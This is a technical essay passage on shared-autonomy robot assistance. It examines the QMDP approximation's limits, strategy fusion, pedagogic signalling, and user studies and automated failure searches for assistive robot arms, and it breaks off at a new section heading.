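In Javdani and colleagues' feeding experiment, many participants gave little input until the robot had turned the fork and moved it near all the bites. They then used the joystick to choose a bite and line up the fork.

This silence probably did little harm. During the first part of the movement, the same assistance was useful for every bite, so the robot didn't need to know which one the person wanted. People started pushing when their choice of bite mattered. This behaviour is better support for the defence than the stronger claim that people always provide input.

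The defence is weaker if the person expects the robot to carry on. As long as the goal probabilities stay the same, a robot hand that gets no input stops at the position with the lowest average cost. A person who has learned to rely on the robot may then wait for it to finish, while the robot can't choose a goal without more input. A robot that planned to gather information could end the standstill by asking, or by moving slightly towards one object to see whether the person objected.

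The controller computes Q_g as if the person will not push again, while its defence assumes that the pushes will continue. This doesn't make the calculation contradictory, because the first assumption is only a way to estimate costs. But if the pushes did stop, the robot would learn nothing more unless it acted to gather information, so gathering information would matter most in that case.

Good assistance may also reduce the evidence about the person's goal, because the person has less reason to touch the joystick as the robot takes over more of the movement. This isn't a problem while the robot's actions are useful for every goal, but it could leave the robot's belief about the goal almost unchanged by the time the goals require different actions.

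### When every goal produces the same push

The controller's model of the person supports the claim that pushes become informative at the right time. In that model, the more wasteful a push is for a goal, the more it counts against that goal.

For example, suppose the hand moves at 10 cm/s, each centimetre costs 1, and the person steers straight at the left object. If the directions to the two objects are 60 degrees apart, each push (one every fiftieth of a second) costs an extra 0.1 if the right object is the goal, and the belief in the left object rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in about 0.4 seconds. If the directions are only 10 degrees apart, the extra cost is 0.003, and the same change would take over 14 seconds if the angle stayed the same. But the angle widens as the hand gets closer, and while it is small the robot can move towards both objects and lose very little, so in open space the evidence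 arrives at about the time the robot needs it.

This timing can fail because the person and the robot don't control the same movements. A two-axis joystick might move the hand only horizontally in its current mode, while the robot can also raise the hand or turn the wrist. If one object is on a low shelf and the other is directly above it, the person pushes forward whichever one they want. The robot has to choose between moving up and moving down, but it can't infer which from the pushes until the person switches to another mode.

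The approximation can also fail when the robot must commit early. In another invented example, a cup stands in line with a bowl, and the robot has to tilt its hand differently for each before it reaches them. Going straight ahead takes 6 seconds with the right tilt, and correcting a wrong one takes 4 more. On this route the person pushes forward whichever object they want, so the robot has to guess the tilt. If it considers both goals equally likely, it needs 8 seconds on average. A detour to the side takes 7 seconds, but the directions to the cup and the bowl differ along it, so the person's pushes reveal the goal in time to choose the right tilt.

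| Route | QMDP score | Exact cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| straight ahead | 6 | 8 |
| detour to the side | 7 | 7 |

QMDP sends the robot straight ahead because it assumes the robot will know the right tilt on either route. The person pushes the joystick the whole time, but the robot has moved to where that input can't help, and QMDP's score does not count this against the route.

### Annoyance as a cost

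Javdani and colleagues describe explicit information gathering in teleoperation as moving the person to a location where their actions would differ most between goals. People might dislike this, because someone who wants to pick up a cup doesn't want the arm to drift away from it just to make their goal clearer.

However, a robot doesn't have to ignore the value of information to avoid annoying people, because an exact planner can include annoyance in the cost. In the cup example, let k be the extra cost of bothering the person with a question. Asking then costs 6.5 + k, and fetching a cup at random still costs 9. The optimal robot asks if k is below 2.5 and otherwise fetches a cup, so it never waits for ever.

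Whether the robot should ask also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If fetching the wrong cup cost 34 instead of 14, say because the robot might spill hot coffee, a random choice would cost 19 on average, and asking would be worthwhile for any k below 12.5. QMDP would not ask in either case, since waiting would still score 5. It therefore avoids needless questions that would irritate the person, but also questions that most people would want it to ask.

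Javdani and colleagues are right that QMDP "will not oppose the user to gather information", but it can still oppose the user for other reasons. It did so in the grasping study when people wanted a different route from the one the robot selected.

The practical argument for QMDP is that annoyance is hard to measure. If a designer set k too low, the robot would ask too many questions or make strange movements. QMDP avoids this risk without needing a value for k.

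### Why a teammate's actions reveal nothing

Javdani and colleagues argue that explicit information gathering isn't possible in the gift-wrapping task, which follows from how they model it. This defence doesn't depend on how often people give input or whether they dislike questions.

In teleoperation, the robot can influence what it learns because it moves the same hand that the person is steering. In the teaming model, the person and the robot each move only their own hand, and the person chooses each movement based on their own goal and hand position, without considering the robot.

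The person's next movement u has probability P(u | h′, g), where h′ is the next position of their hand and g is their goal. The robot's action a affects neither h′ nor u, so whatever the robot does, it sees the same movements with the same probabilities and ends up with the same beliefs. Information still has positive value, because seeing the person reach for a box helps the robot avoid that box. But this value is the same for every action, so the robot gains nothing by choosing an action for the information it brings.

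This removes the objection that QMDP overlooks informative actions, but it doesn't make QMDP exact. The robot still plans as if the person's next movement will reveal which box they want, even if it needs to see several movements to find out.

It also holds only within the model. A real person might respond to the robot's reach for a box by choosing a different one, or by pulling back and waiting, and the robot could learn something about their plans from either reaction. The robot could also ask which box they want next, but the model doesn't include that action. Javdani and colleagues mention work by Sadigh and colleagues on autonomous cars that predict how other drivers will respond to their movements and use those predictions to infer what the drivers are like. A gift-wrapping robot could learn from people's reactions in the same way, but only if its model included them.

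## Counting on knowledge before it arrives, and the distance from optimal assistance

Even when every action gives the robot the same amount of information about the goal, as in the gift-wrapping model, QMDP can choose badly because it assumes the robot will know the goal sooner than it actually will. It can send the robot to a place where it has to choose between the goals before it knows which one the user wants.

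### Two routes to the same pair of objects

In this invented example, a robot hand can take either of two routes to a pair of objects, and the person is equally likely to want either object. Each step or wait adds a penalty of 1.

The middle route forks after step 5 and takes 8 steps to reach either object. The other route forks after step 1 and takes 7 steps if the hand enters the correct branch. Its branches are too narrow for the hand to turn around in, so entering the wrong one adds 6 steps. The person's pushes reveal the goal after step 4, whatever the robot has done.

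| First action | QMDP score | Exact cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start along the middle route | 8 | 8 |
| step to the early fork | 7 | 10 |
| wait | 8 | 9 |

The middle route really does take 8 steps, because the robot learns the goal one step before it has to choose a side. At the early fork, it has to choose three steps before it learns the goal. If it waits there for three steps and then takes the correct branch, the total is 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 steps. If it guesses, it takes 7 or 13 steps, an average of 10. Going back and taking the middle route also takes 10 steps in total.

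QMDP assumes the goal will be known on arrival at the fork, so it scores that route at 7 and takes it. At the fork, waiting has the lowest score, 7, compared with 8 for going back and 9 for entering either branch. The robot therefore waits until the goal becomes known, because QMDP assumes at each step that this will happen one step later. The robot's actual score is 10, and the optimal score is 8.

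A bonus for informative actions wouldn't prevent this mistake about when the robot will know the goal, since all the actions are equally informative.

Each step of Javdani and colleagues' arm controller lasts 20 milliseconds, and QMDP assumes that the robot will know the goal by the next step. This assumption is almost never true, but it often does little harm. When a hand reaches a fork in open space, the person starts to push towards one branch, and waiting half a second for that push makes little difference. The assumption does more harm at the early fork because the goal stays hidden for three steps after the hand gets there, and because the hand can't back out of a wrong branch.

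### Clairvoyance and strategy fusion

Card-game programs make the same mistake. Smaill's (2008) lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence*, which follow a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, describe how the bridge program GIB chose its cards. It generated 100 deals that fitted the bidding and picked the card that won the most tricks on average over those deals. Within each deal, the program could work out the best play with all the cards face up. This is hindsight optimization, with the hidden cards in place of the hidden goal. GIB had to sample because a player who can see two of the four hands faces 10,400,600 possible divisions of the other 26 cards.

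*Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, another set of course slides, uses the name "averaging over clairvoyance" for this method, because it assumes that everyone can see all the cards once they have been dealt. The slides illustrate the problem with two roads over three days:

- On day 1, the traveller can collect one pot of gold at the end of road A. Road B forks, with two pots on the left and a fatal collision with a bus on the right.
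- On day 2, the two sides of the fork have changed places.
- On day 3, the traveller knows that one side has the gold and the other the bus, but not which is which.

Road B is better on both day 1 and day 2, so averaging the two days gives it a value of two pots of gold. A traveller who relies on that average on day 3 has an even chance of being hit by the bus. The robot at the early fork is in the same position, except that it learns which branch is correct if it waits.

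An action that is optimal in every possible case may not be optimal when the case is unknown, although Smaill's slides list as a special case that an action is optimal if it is optimal for every deal. Road B is the best road on both days, and stepping to the early fork is the best first step for both objects. In each example, the solutions for the separate cases share a first action but require different next actions, at a point where nobody can yet tell the cases apart. Smaill then warns that an action's value is not the average of its values in all the actual states, because it depends on what the player will believe at the time.

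Researchers who study card games call this error strategy fusion, a term that goes back to Frank and Basin (1998), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*. "Left when the gold is on the left" and "right when the gold is on the right" are each sensible strategies for someone who can see the gold. Averaging fuses them into a single strategy that a player who can't see the gold can't follow. Frank and Basin were arguing against the hope that a program could deal with hidden cards by considering a statistically significant sample of the possible deals. A larger sample doesn't help with the roads, and it wouldn't help at the early fork, where QMDP already includes both goals with exactly the right probabilities and still arrives at 7.

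They identified a second problem, non-locality, which *The αµ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* explains as choosing locally optimal moves that are globally inferior. It arises when a better-informed opponent can steer the play. The shared autonomy model has no such opponent, because the person's pushes follow fixed probabilities for each goal, so only strategy fusion applies to it.

One remedy is to assume that knowledge arrives later. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) delays solving each possible world separately until the search has reached a certain depth. QMDP corresponds to a depth of one. In the two-route example, a robot that assumed it would know the goal after two steps would score the early fork at 8, the same as the middle route. With a depth of three, the early fork scores 9, and the robot takes the middle route. So the planner can choose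 correctly without looking ahead to step 4. But three steps of the arm controller cover only 0.06 seconds, and the number of possible histories multiplies with each step.

The method is useful despite strategy fusion. According to the paper on αµ, the best bridge and Skat programs use it, although αµ outperformed it in bridge.

### The gap in the estimate and the loss of the policy

In the two-route example, QMDP predicts a time of 7, the best possible robot takes 8, and a robot that follows QMDP takes 10. The bound gap is the difference between the predicted and optimal times, here 1, and it doesn't make the person wait longer. The policy loss is the extra time the person waits because the robot follows QMDP instead of the optimal policy, here 2.

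The bound gap has a meaning of its own. Suppose that someone offers to tell the robot the goal before it moves, at a price of k. If the robot accepts, it takes the short route without a mistake and pays k + 7 in total. If it declines and plans perfectly, it pays 8. The offer is worth taking up to a price of 1. In general, the most that an optimal robot should pay to learn the goal at once is

V(x, b) − Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x)

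In decision theory, this is the expected value of perfect information. It can't be negative, because the average of the known-goal values is an optimistic bound. In this example the QMDP score equals that average, since the same first step is best for both objects. In general the score can be higher. For the hand moving between two cups, the average was 8 seconds and the score was 8.5. The remaining gap is then the value of learning the goal right after the next action.

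A robot that follows QMDP would save 3 if someone told it the goal, which is more than an optimal robot would save. The QMDP robot could save 2 of those 3 by taking the middle route, without being told the goal.

The size of the gap is a poor predictor of the size of the loss. In the next table, the routes are the same and only the time at which the goal becomes known changes.

| Goal becomes known after | QMDP predicts | Optimum | QMDP pays | Bound gap | Policy loss |
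| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| step 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| step 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| step 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| step 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| step 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The gap stays at 1 from the second row on because the middle route limits how much an optimal robot can lose. QMDP never takes that route, so its loss keeps growing. In the last row, QMDP keeps waiting, although it would do better to guess at the fork, at an average cost of 10. In the second row, the robot acts optimally even though the estimate is too low.

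If the gap is zero, the loss is also zero, except possibly when routes tie. Suppose the early fork took 8 steps on the correct branch, and the goal became known after step 4. Both routes would score 8, which is also the optimum, so there would be no gap. A robot that broke the tie in favour of the early fork would still take 11 steps.

### How the prediction slips

The extra cost builds up in a regular way, which also shows when there is none. At each step, write U for the average of the known-goal values and L for the lowest QMDP score:

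U = Σ_g b(g) · V_g(x)

L = min_a Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

L is never below U. The difference is how much the robot loses by having to choose one action for all the goals at this step, assuming it learns the goal immediately afterwards.

At every step QMDP predicts that the rest of the task will cost L. This prediction consists of the cost of the chosen action plus the average value of U at the next step. But at the next step the robot still doesn't know the goal, so its new prediction is L instead of U. The predicted total has risen by L − U on average. The same thing happens one step later, and so on until the task ends. Adding up the rises gives

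actual cost − first prediction = expected sum of (L − U) over all steps after the first

At the early fork, the hand is 6 steps from either object if the robot knows which branch to take, so U is 6. The best shared action is to wait, so L is 7. The robot spends three steps there, and L exceeds U by 1 at each one. The predicted total therefore rises by 1 each time, from 7 to the actual total of 10.

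(The result needs the same conditions as the proof of the bound. The predictions and the actual run have to follow the same model of the person, and the task has to end.)

### When the approximation is exact

L equals U when a single action is best for every goal that is still possible. If that holds at every step after the first along the path the robot takes, the sum is zero and the robot's actual cost equals the cost QMDP predicted. Its policy is then optimal as well, because the optimal cost can't be lower than the prediction or higher than the robot's actual cost.

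This can happen while the goal is still hidden. On the grid with two objects, a step forward was the best action for both until the hand reached their row. If the person's pushes reveal the goal by then, QMDP finishes in 8 steps, the fewest possible even for a robot that knew the goal from the start. The middle route would make QMDP exact in the same way if the early fork didn't exist.

In the other case, the robot actually learns the goal right after its next action. Only one goal is possible from then on, so one action is trivially best for every possible goal. The first action may still be a compromise, such as moving the hand straight ahead between two cups, and QMDP evaluates that compromise correctly.

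A real belief rarely reaches certainty, but the result still holds approximately when the belief is close to certain. If the robot acts on the most likely goal, and a wrong step adds at most a time D under any other goal, L − U is at most D multiplied by the probability of the other goals. With a belief of 0.99 and a D of 1.5 seconds, this is 0.015 seconds for each step taken in doubt. The difference is large when the robot is unsure and a mistake would add a lot of time, as in front of the two narrow passages. The robot can detect this in advance because it already computes every number in L and U.

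### A person who signals the goal in one step

So far, we have treated the person's input as evidence about the goal without assuming that the person is trying to reveal it. A person who knows that a robot is trying to help can reveal the goal sooner by choosing actions that make it clear. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of problems in which such a person reveals the goal in a single action with no loss of reward, so that QMDP's assumption becomes true.

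In one kind of assistance game, the person and the robot have the same costs, but only the person knows the goal. In each step the person acts first, and the robot sees the action before it responds. An extension of QMDP to this game plans the present step under uncertainty and assumes that afterwards both players know the goal and act as one. The important difference from Javdani and colleagues' model is that the person may be pedagogic, choosing an action partly for what the robot will infer from it. A pragmatic robot takes this into account when it interprets the action. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if alone, as the arm controller does when it interprets the joystick.

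The example is a block-building task with two possible shapes, each made of four blocks. The person places the first block, which reveals nothing about the intended shape, and the robot puts one on top of it. The person and the robot then place one more block each. The low shape needs both of these at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Translated into costs, a correct block is 0 and a misplaced one is 2.

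Suppose the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the low shape has to do this. Someone who wants the tall shape could place either block first, so a literal robot gives this action a probability of one half under the tall shape. If b is the prior belief in the low shape, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief a literal robot can reach, even if it assumes the person never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it an inference ceiling. The robot places its own block at the side only if this belief is above 1/2, which requires a prior above 1/3.

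Below that prior, the person can't get the low shape. With a prior of 0.2, a block at the side raises the belief to only 0.33, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. A block on top rules out the low shape, so the robot puts the last block at the side and also completes the tall shape. The QMDP calculation is correct given the robot's belief, but neither action gets the person what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

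The pragmatic robot gets out of this by a chain of reasoning. It imagines a person who expects to work with a literal robot that responds with some randomness, favouring better actions without always choosing the best. With a prior of 0.2 and a moderate amount of randomness, their formulas give the person these expected costs:

| Person's block | Person wants the low shape | Person wants the tall shape |
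| --- | --- | --- |
| at the side | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| on top | 2.24 | 0.24 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the block on top, because that leaves the literal robot less uncertain. Someone who wants the low shape should still start at the side. Each shape goes with a different first action, so when the pragmatic robot sees a block placed at the side, its belief in the low shape rises to 1 from any prior above zero, and it builds the right shape.

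Their theorem covers every game that is "action-separable" in the present situation and at the present belief. Two conditions define this:

1. Every goal has at least one best action for the pedagogic person, and no such action is also best for another goal.
2. Signalling is free. After any of these actions, the robot can still achieve the lowest cost that would have been possible if it had known the goal from the start.

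In such a game, the pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot together play optimally over the whole task if both are perfectly rational in the limit. This is because the person's action reveals the goal, and the pair then achieves the known-goal cost. No pair of strategies can do better, so the optimistic bound equals the true optimum. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because both have the same costs.

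Checking the conditions takes little computation, which grows with the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, and the algorithm identifies games that are not action-separable. Many teleoperation tasks will fail the check. Each goal needs its own signal, so a person with four joystick directions can't signal five goals in one step. Signaling must also not worsen performance, but when one cup stands behind another, a forward push is best for both, and a sideways push to tell them apart would lengthen the trip. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work signals that only narrow the list of goals.

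The theorem also depends on how people actually behave, and the paper's results are calculations from the model. The signal depends on a preference that can be very weak. If the imagined literal robot almost always chooses its best action, the two opening moves are almost equally good for someone who wants the tall shape, and only an extremely precise person would reliably choose the better one. Even in the moderate case in the table, a person who chooses noisily can leave the robot in doubt. With the paper's rationality parameter at 1, a block at the side raises a prior of 0.2 to only 0.31, compared with 0.71 when the parameter is 5.

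A person who doesn't signal at all causes more trouble. Suppose that people who want the tall shape start at the side half the time, as the literal model assumes. The pragmatic robot takes every such block as a request for the low shape. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, the two robots build the wrong shape this often:

| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| acts as if alone | 20% | 40% |
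| signals the goal | 20% | 0% |

The paper acknowledges that earlier work raised this kind of objection. It answers that a pragmatic robot responds more to the person whether or not its model of them is accurate, which gives the person more control. That is a fair defence if people get several attempts, since someone who gets the wrong shape can start with the other block next time. With the literal robot, a person who wants the low shape has nothing else to try. In this example, the literal reading is safer for a single attempt with someone who has never used the robot.

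### A bound for help that people can ignore

Another way to limit the damage is to make wrong help harmless. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) first shows that the hidden-goal problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, even if every action's outcome is certain. Having an arm that moves exactly as commanded therefore doesn't remove the worst-case difficulty.

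Fern and Tadepalli then restrict the problem to helper action MDPs, in which the person accepts the assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. Some classes of these problems are still PSPACE-complete, others are NP-complete, and one can be solved in polynomial time. But for all of them, they show that the entropy of the initial goal distribution bounds the regret of a myopic policy, one that doesn't plan ahead. Regret here is how much worse the policy does than an assistant that knows the goal from the start.

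A simplified case shows where the entropy comes from. Suppose that each goal calls for exactly one action in every situation. The assistant offers an action. If it is right, the person accepts it at no cost. Otherwise, the person ignores the offer and performs the right action, at a cost of 1. An assistant that knew the goal would have a total cost of 0, so the regret is the number of wrong offers.

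Let the assistant always offer the action with the highest probability p of being right. If the offer is wrong, the goals that called for it drop out, and at most 1 − p of the probability is left. The person's own action then narrows the list to the goals that call for that action. Together these had a probability of at most p, because p was the highest for any action. The smaller of p and 1 − p is never above one half, so each wrong offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. The true goal g always stays on the list with its initial probability b(g), which limits the number of wrong offers to log₂(1/b(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

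Σ_g b(g) · log₂(1/b(g))

which is the entropy in bits.

With eight equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most three wrong offers. If the goals are not equally likely, the limit is lower on average, but a person with a rare goal may have to ignore more wrong offers, up to nine for a goal with a probability of one in a thousand. Fern and Tadepalli also give a variant of their policy whose worst-case regret is logarithmic in the number of goals, whatever their distribution. In the simplified case, an assistant can achieve this by treating all the goals as equally likely at the start.

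QMDP makes the same offers in this case, apart from ties. Once the assistant knows the goal, it makes no more mistakes, so Q_g is 0 if the offered action is right for goal g and 1 if it is wrong. The QMDP score is then the probability that the offer is wrong, so the offer most likely to be right has the lowest score. The entropy bound therefore applies to QMDP here.

It doesn't cover QMDP in general. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of one bit, yet QMDP's regret in the two-route example is 10 − 7 = 3. If the goal becomes known one step later, the regret rises to 4 but the entropy stays at one bit. The person in that example can't ignore the robot's choice of route, because the hand is already at the fork.

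Robot arms mostly resemble the two-route example. A person can push against a wrong movement, but by then the hand has already moved and has to come back. An assistant that only suggests the next movement, and lets the person decline it with a tap, would be much closer to the setting where the bound applies.

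## Tests with people and against other planners

In the worked examples, assuming that the goal would soon be known led to anything from no loss to an endless wait. The effect on a real robot arm depends on how people steer, where the objects are, and what the cost function penalizes, so researchers have to test it. The main studies with people compare QMDP with predict-then-act assistance. There is much less evidence on the separate question of how much QMDP loses by ignoring the value of information.

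### Grasping objects

In the grasping study by Javdani and colleagues, ten people with robotics experience used joysticks to pick up three objects. Each person grasped every object once with the QMDP controller and once with blending. If someone knocked an object over or closed the hand too early, they repeated the trial and the failed attempt didn't count. This happened twice with each method.

The participants were faster with QMDP (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they didn't like it more. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (QMDP), their average preference was 2.9. With so few people, this wasn't significantly different from neutral. They did feel significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). One participant got faster with QMDP after practice but still disliked the feeling that "it has a mind of its own".

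Javdani and colleagues had expected participants to prefer the faster method, as people had in earlier studies. Grasping was fairly easy without help, so the time saved may not have made up for the arm moving in ways participants hadn't asked for.

### Picking up food

The feeding study used a harder task. Participants had to position a fork, held by a robot arm, directly above one of three bites of food on a plate. They had to switch between three joystick modes to control all six directions of movement and rotation. Once the fork was in position, the robot speared the bite by itself.

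Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people, who made five attempts with each of four methods: QMDP, blending, the joystick without assistance, and a fully autonomous robot that chose the bite. The analysis leaves out one person who didn't understand the instructions, and another has no results for blending because one of the robot's fingers broke.

On average, people using QMDP had the fork in position after 18.5 seconds, while blending took 29.4 seconds just to reach its confidence threshold. The task starts with its most tedious part, turning the fork to point downwards, which the QMDP controller could do immediately. Blending couldn't predict which bite the person wanted until they had turned the fork themselves. With QMDP, 8 of the 22 participants never had to switch modes.

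QMDP significantly reduced time, mode switches and joystick movement compared with both blending and the unassisted joystick. People also got the bite they wanted more often with QMDP (p = 0.0498 against blending, only just below the usual limit of 0.05, and p = 0.021 against no assistance). Blending reduced joystick movement, but it wasn't significantly better than no assistance on speed, success or mode switches.

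This time, people ranked QMDP above blending (p = 0.006), even though they again felt less in control. The autonomous robot was the fastest, but one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

When the camera misplaced a bite, the controller resisted people's corrections, but some people still managed to spear the bite. QMDP had the highest average success rate, slightly but not significantly above the autonomous robot's, which Javdani and colleagues attribute to people fine-tuning the position. The resistance comes from the controller's list of bite positions, which doesn't include the right one, and not from the QMDP approximation. An exact planner with the same list would also pull towards the wrong place.

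### Wrapping gifts

Javdani and colleagues tested the gift-wrapping task with 28 people and excluded two for not following the directions. The QMDP robot kept updating its belief about the person's next box and adjusted its movement. The predict-then-act robot waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's next, chose a different box, and then stopped responding to the person until it had stamped that box. A third robot stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance.

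| Robot | Time until the robot finished | Time until both finished | Trials with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| fixed order | 46.4 s | 58.6 s | 12 of 26 |
| predict-then-act | 56.7 s | 60.6 s | 8 of 26 |
| QMDP | 64.6 s | 65.9 s | 0 of 26 |

A collision here means the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. The predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44% of the time, or roughly a quarter of a second per trial, and the QMDP robot never was (p = 0.027). This comparison excludes another five participants because the tracking camera failed.

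The QMDP team took about five seconds longer to finish because the robot was slower than the person. This was partly because the other two robots used a separate motion planner, CHOMP, which produces more efficient movements. The extra time therefore doesn't show that averaging over goals is slow, and a faster QMDP robot might not have avoided every collision.

People's ratings didn't differ significantly between the robots, but they gave lower ratings after trials with a collision (p = 0.018).

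*Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* (Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, 2016) had already reported this experiment, so the two papers provide only one result. According to the 2016 abstract, the method reduced both collisions and people's idle time compared with predict-then-act. But in the later paper, the reduction in idle time is significant only compared with the fixed order (0.46 seconds against 1.62).

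### Early help and averaging over goals

The three studies provide good evidence that a robot can help usefully before it knows the goal, but weaker evidence that it has to average over the goals to do so.

The study can't separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of starting early, because it didn't include a robot that always helps with the most likely bite, without waiting for any level of confidence. Such a robot would also turn the fork downwards right away, because every bite requires this. It might then have to change direction above the plate, but it could still save much of the time that QMDP saved.

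The gift-wrapping study has a similar problem. Its two adaptive robots predicted the person's goal with the same method, which makes the comparison cleaner, but only one kept watching the person after choosing a box. Javdani and colleagues attribute the collisions to this difference. A robot that always planned for the single most likely box but kept updating its choice might also have avoided many of them.

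Javdani and colleagues cite some evidence from another task, avoiding pedestrians. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that planning with a distribution over the pedestrians' goals worked better than planning with only the most likely goal. However, they used the SARSOP planner, which accounts for the value of future observations, so their result supports using the full distribution but not QMDP in particular.

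In each of the three studies, the methods differed in their planners and also in when they started helping, how they combined the person's input with the robot's, or how they moved the arm. None of the robots planned actions to gather information, so the results can't show what QMDP loses by not doing so. Javdani's later experiment with an on-screen grid kept QMDP and changed the model of how people respond to help, so it measured the benefit of a better model of the person.

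To isolate the effect of the approximation, a study would have to give two robots the same belief, cost function and possible movements, and change only how they score each action. This is difficult with an arm that moves continuously, but would be much easier in a game with a limited number of positions. Assistants for cooperative games already exist, including *CAPIR* (2012) and a related system, POMCoP. Javdani and colleagues say that both infer a player's intentions and use a POMDP to choose how to help.

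### Comparison with a planner that values information

The experiments on robot hands by Koval and colleagues support using QMDP where information is easy to get. The drone example by Arora and colleagues is the opposite case, because the drone must give something up to get the information it needs. No person is involved and both planners use the same model, so any difference in their scores comes from the planning.

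The drone starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid, with the car in one of the other eight cells. The move that finds the car earns 100 points, while other moves lose 1 and climbing loses 2, as before. The search ends when the drone returns to the middle or has lost more than 5 points. If the car's location were known, the drone would score 99 when the car was in a neighbouring cell and 97 when it was in a corner, for an average of 98. When the location is unknown, the best policy is to climb first, which averages 96. Arora and colleagues report a score of 34.125 for hindsight optimization, almost 62 points below the best policy.

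That loss looks too large. The figure of 34.125 is exactly what a drone would score if it checked three cells and then returned to the middle without having found the car:

(99 + 97 + 97 − 5 × 4) / 8 = 34.125

The three positive numbers are its scores when the car is in one of the cells it checks, and it loses 4 points in each of the other five cases. But a QMDP drone wouldn't give up like this, because returning to the middle ends the search and scores −1, while moving on to the next cell could still lead to the car.

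If we apply the QMDP formula at every step, the drone flies around the edge of the grid and can check six of the eight cells before it runs out of points. Its scores for these cells are 99, 97, 97, 95, 95 and 94, and it loses 6 points if the car is in either of the other two:

(99 + 97 + 97 + 95 + 95 + 94 − 2 × 6) / 8 = 70.6

QMDP therefore loses about 25 points by not climbing. This is still a serious loss, because the drone misses the car a quarter of the time, whereas climbing would have guaranteed finding it.

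The decision not to climb is also very close. At the start, QMDP gives moving a score of 96.5 and climbing a score of 96. If climbing cost 1 point instead of 2, its score would be 97 and QMDP would climb. It would do so because climbing doesn't risk a move in the wrong direction, not because it reveals the car. A small change in one cost can eliminate the loss, so we can't infer much from this example about how much QMDP loses in general.

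Arora and colleagues also state a theorem that these methods lose at least the value of the information minus the cost of getting it. For this to work, the value of the information has to be measured against the best policy that never takes the informative action. Their definition measures it against the true optimum, so the difference can't be positive, because the optimal policy already gathers the information whenever it's worth the cost. With the right baseline, the theorem gives a minimum loss of 25.4 points for the drone, which is exactly what QMDP loses.

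For shared autonomy, the example is most relevant when the person has stopped pushing or when their pushes are the same for every goal.

### Searching for failures automatically

User studies can cover only a few arrangements of objects. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of a cooking robot that works well with every participant in a study, then drops a pot of boiling water in a home where the stove is far from the sink. Testing every possible kitchen in simulation would take too long, so he suggests searching for realistic situations in which the robot fails.

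Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied this idea to the public code of Javdani and colleagues' arm controller. In their simulations, a person steers towards one of two bottles on a table. The search can move the bottles and make the person's path less direct. It uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

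1. Divide all scenarios into cells by the distance between the bottles and by how far the person's path deviates from a straight line.
2. Simulate 100 random scenarios and keep the slowest one in each cell.
3. Pick one of the saved scenarios at random, change it slightly, and simulate the new version.
4. Save the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it is slower than the one already there, then return to step 3.

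Each search simulated 10,000 scenarios, with a limit of 10 seconds per scenario. It found scenarios for 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling.

Predictably, the arm went to the wrong bottle when the person's path was so indirect that it looked like evidence for that bottle. But the arm also failed when the person steered almost perfectly, if one bottle was close behind the other and the person wanted the one at the back. It reached the front bottle and stayed there, even though the person was still steering towards the one behind it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced failures on a real arm and joystick.

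### Why the arm stops at the nearer bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failure to the controller's cost function. With this function, a slow push near a bottle counts as evidence for that bottle, just as a pause does.

This example uses the invented numbers from the arm controller. Suppose one bottle is 1 cm ahead of the hand and the other is 9 cm ahead in the same direction. The person pushes straight towards the far bottle at half the normal speed. In each cycle of a fiftieth of a second, this push wastes 0.01 units if the near bottle is the goal and 0.09 if the far one is. If the hand stays about where it is, the belief that the near bottle is the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.88 in half a second, even though the person has only pushed towards the far one.

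The simulated person also pushes more gently as the hand approaches each waypoint on their path. Once the robot is confident that the near bottle is the goal, its movement towards that bottle cancels these weak pushes.

Two checks support this explanation. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the part of the cost function that penalizes steps less near a target, the arm reached the right bottle in both of the failures they examined. The arm also got unstuck when the simulated person pushed as hard as possible. A real person could therefore reach the second bottle, but only by strongly resisting the robot's assistance.

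Even an exact planner would have this problem if it used the same model of the person, because it would interpret the pushes the same way and become just as confident about the wrong bottle. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest changing the model instead, for example by modeling the person as able to change their mind or, when objects are close together, by shrinking the region where steps carry a small penalty.

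Their searches found no failures when the bottles were far apart and the person steered well. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues later found failures under these conditions too, in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023). They trained a neural network to predict each scenario's outcome, which let their search try many more scenarios before choosing which to simulate. An automatic search can show that a failure is possible, but if it finds none in a region, it may just not have explored that region well enough.

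The searches also can't show how common a failure is, because they look for the worst cases. Bhatt and colleagues describe the failures as rare in practice and say that a study in which people use the robot freely would need a very large number of participants to observe them.

### Whether blending fails less often

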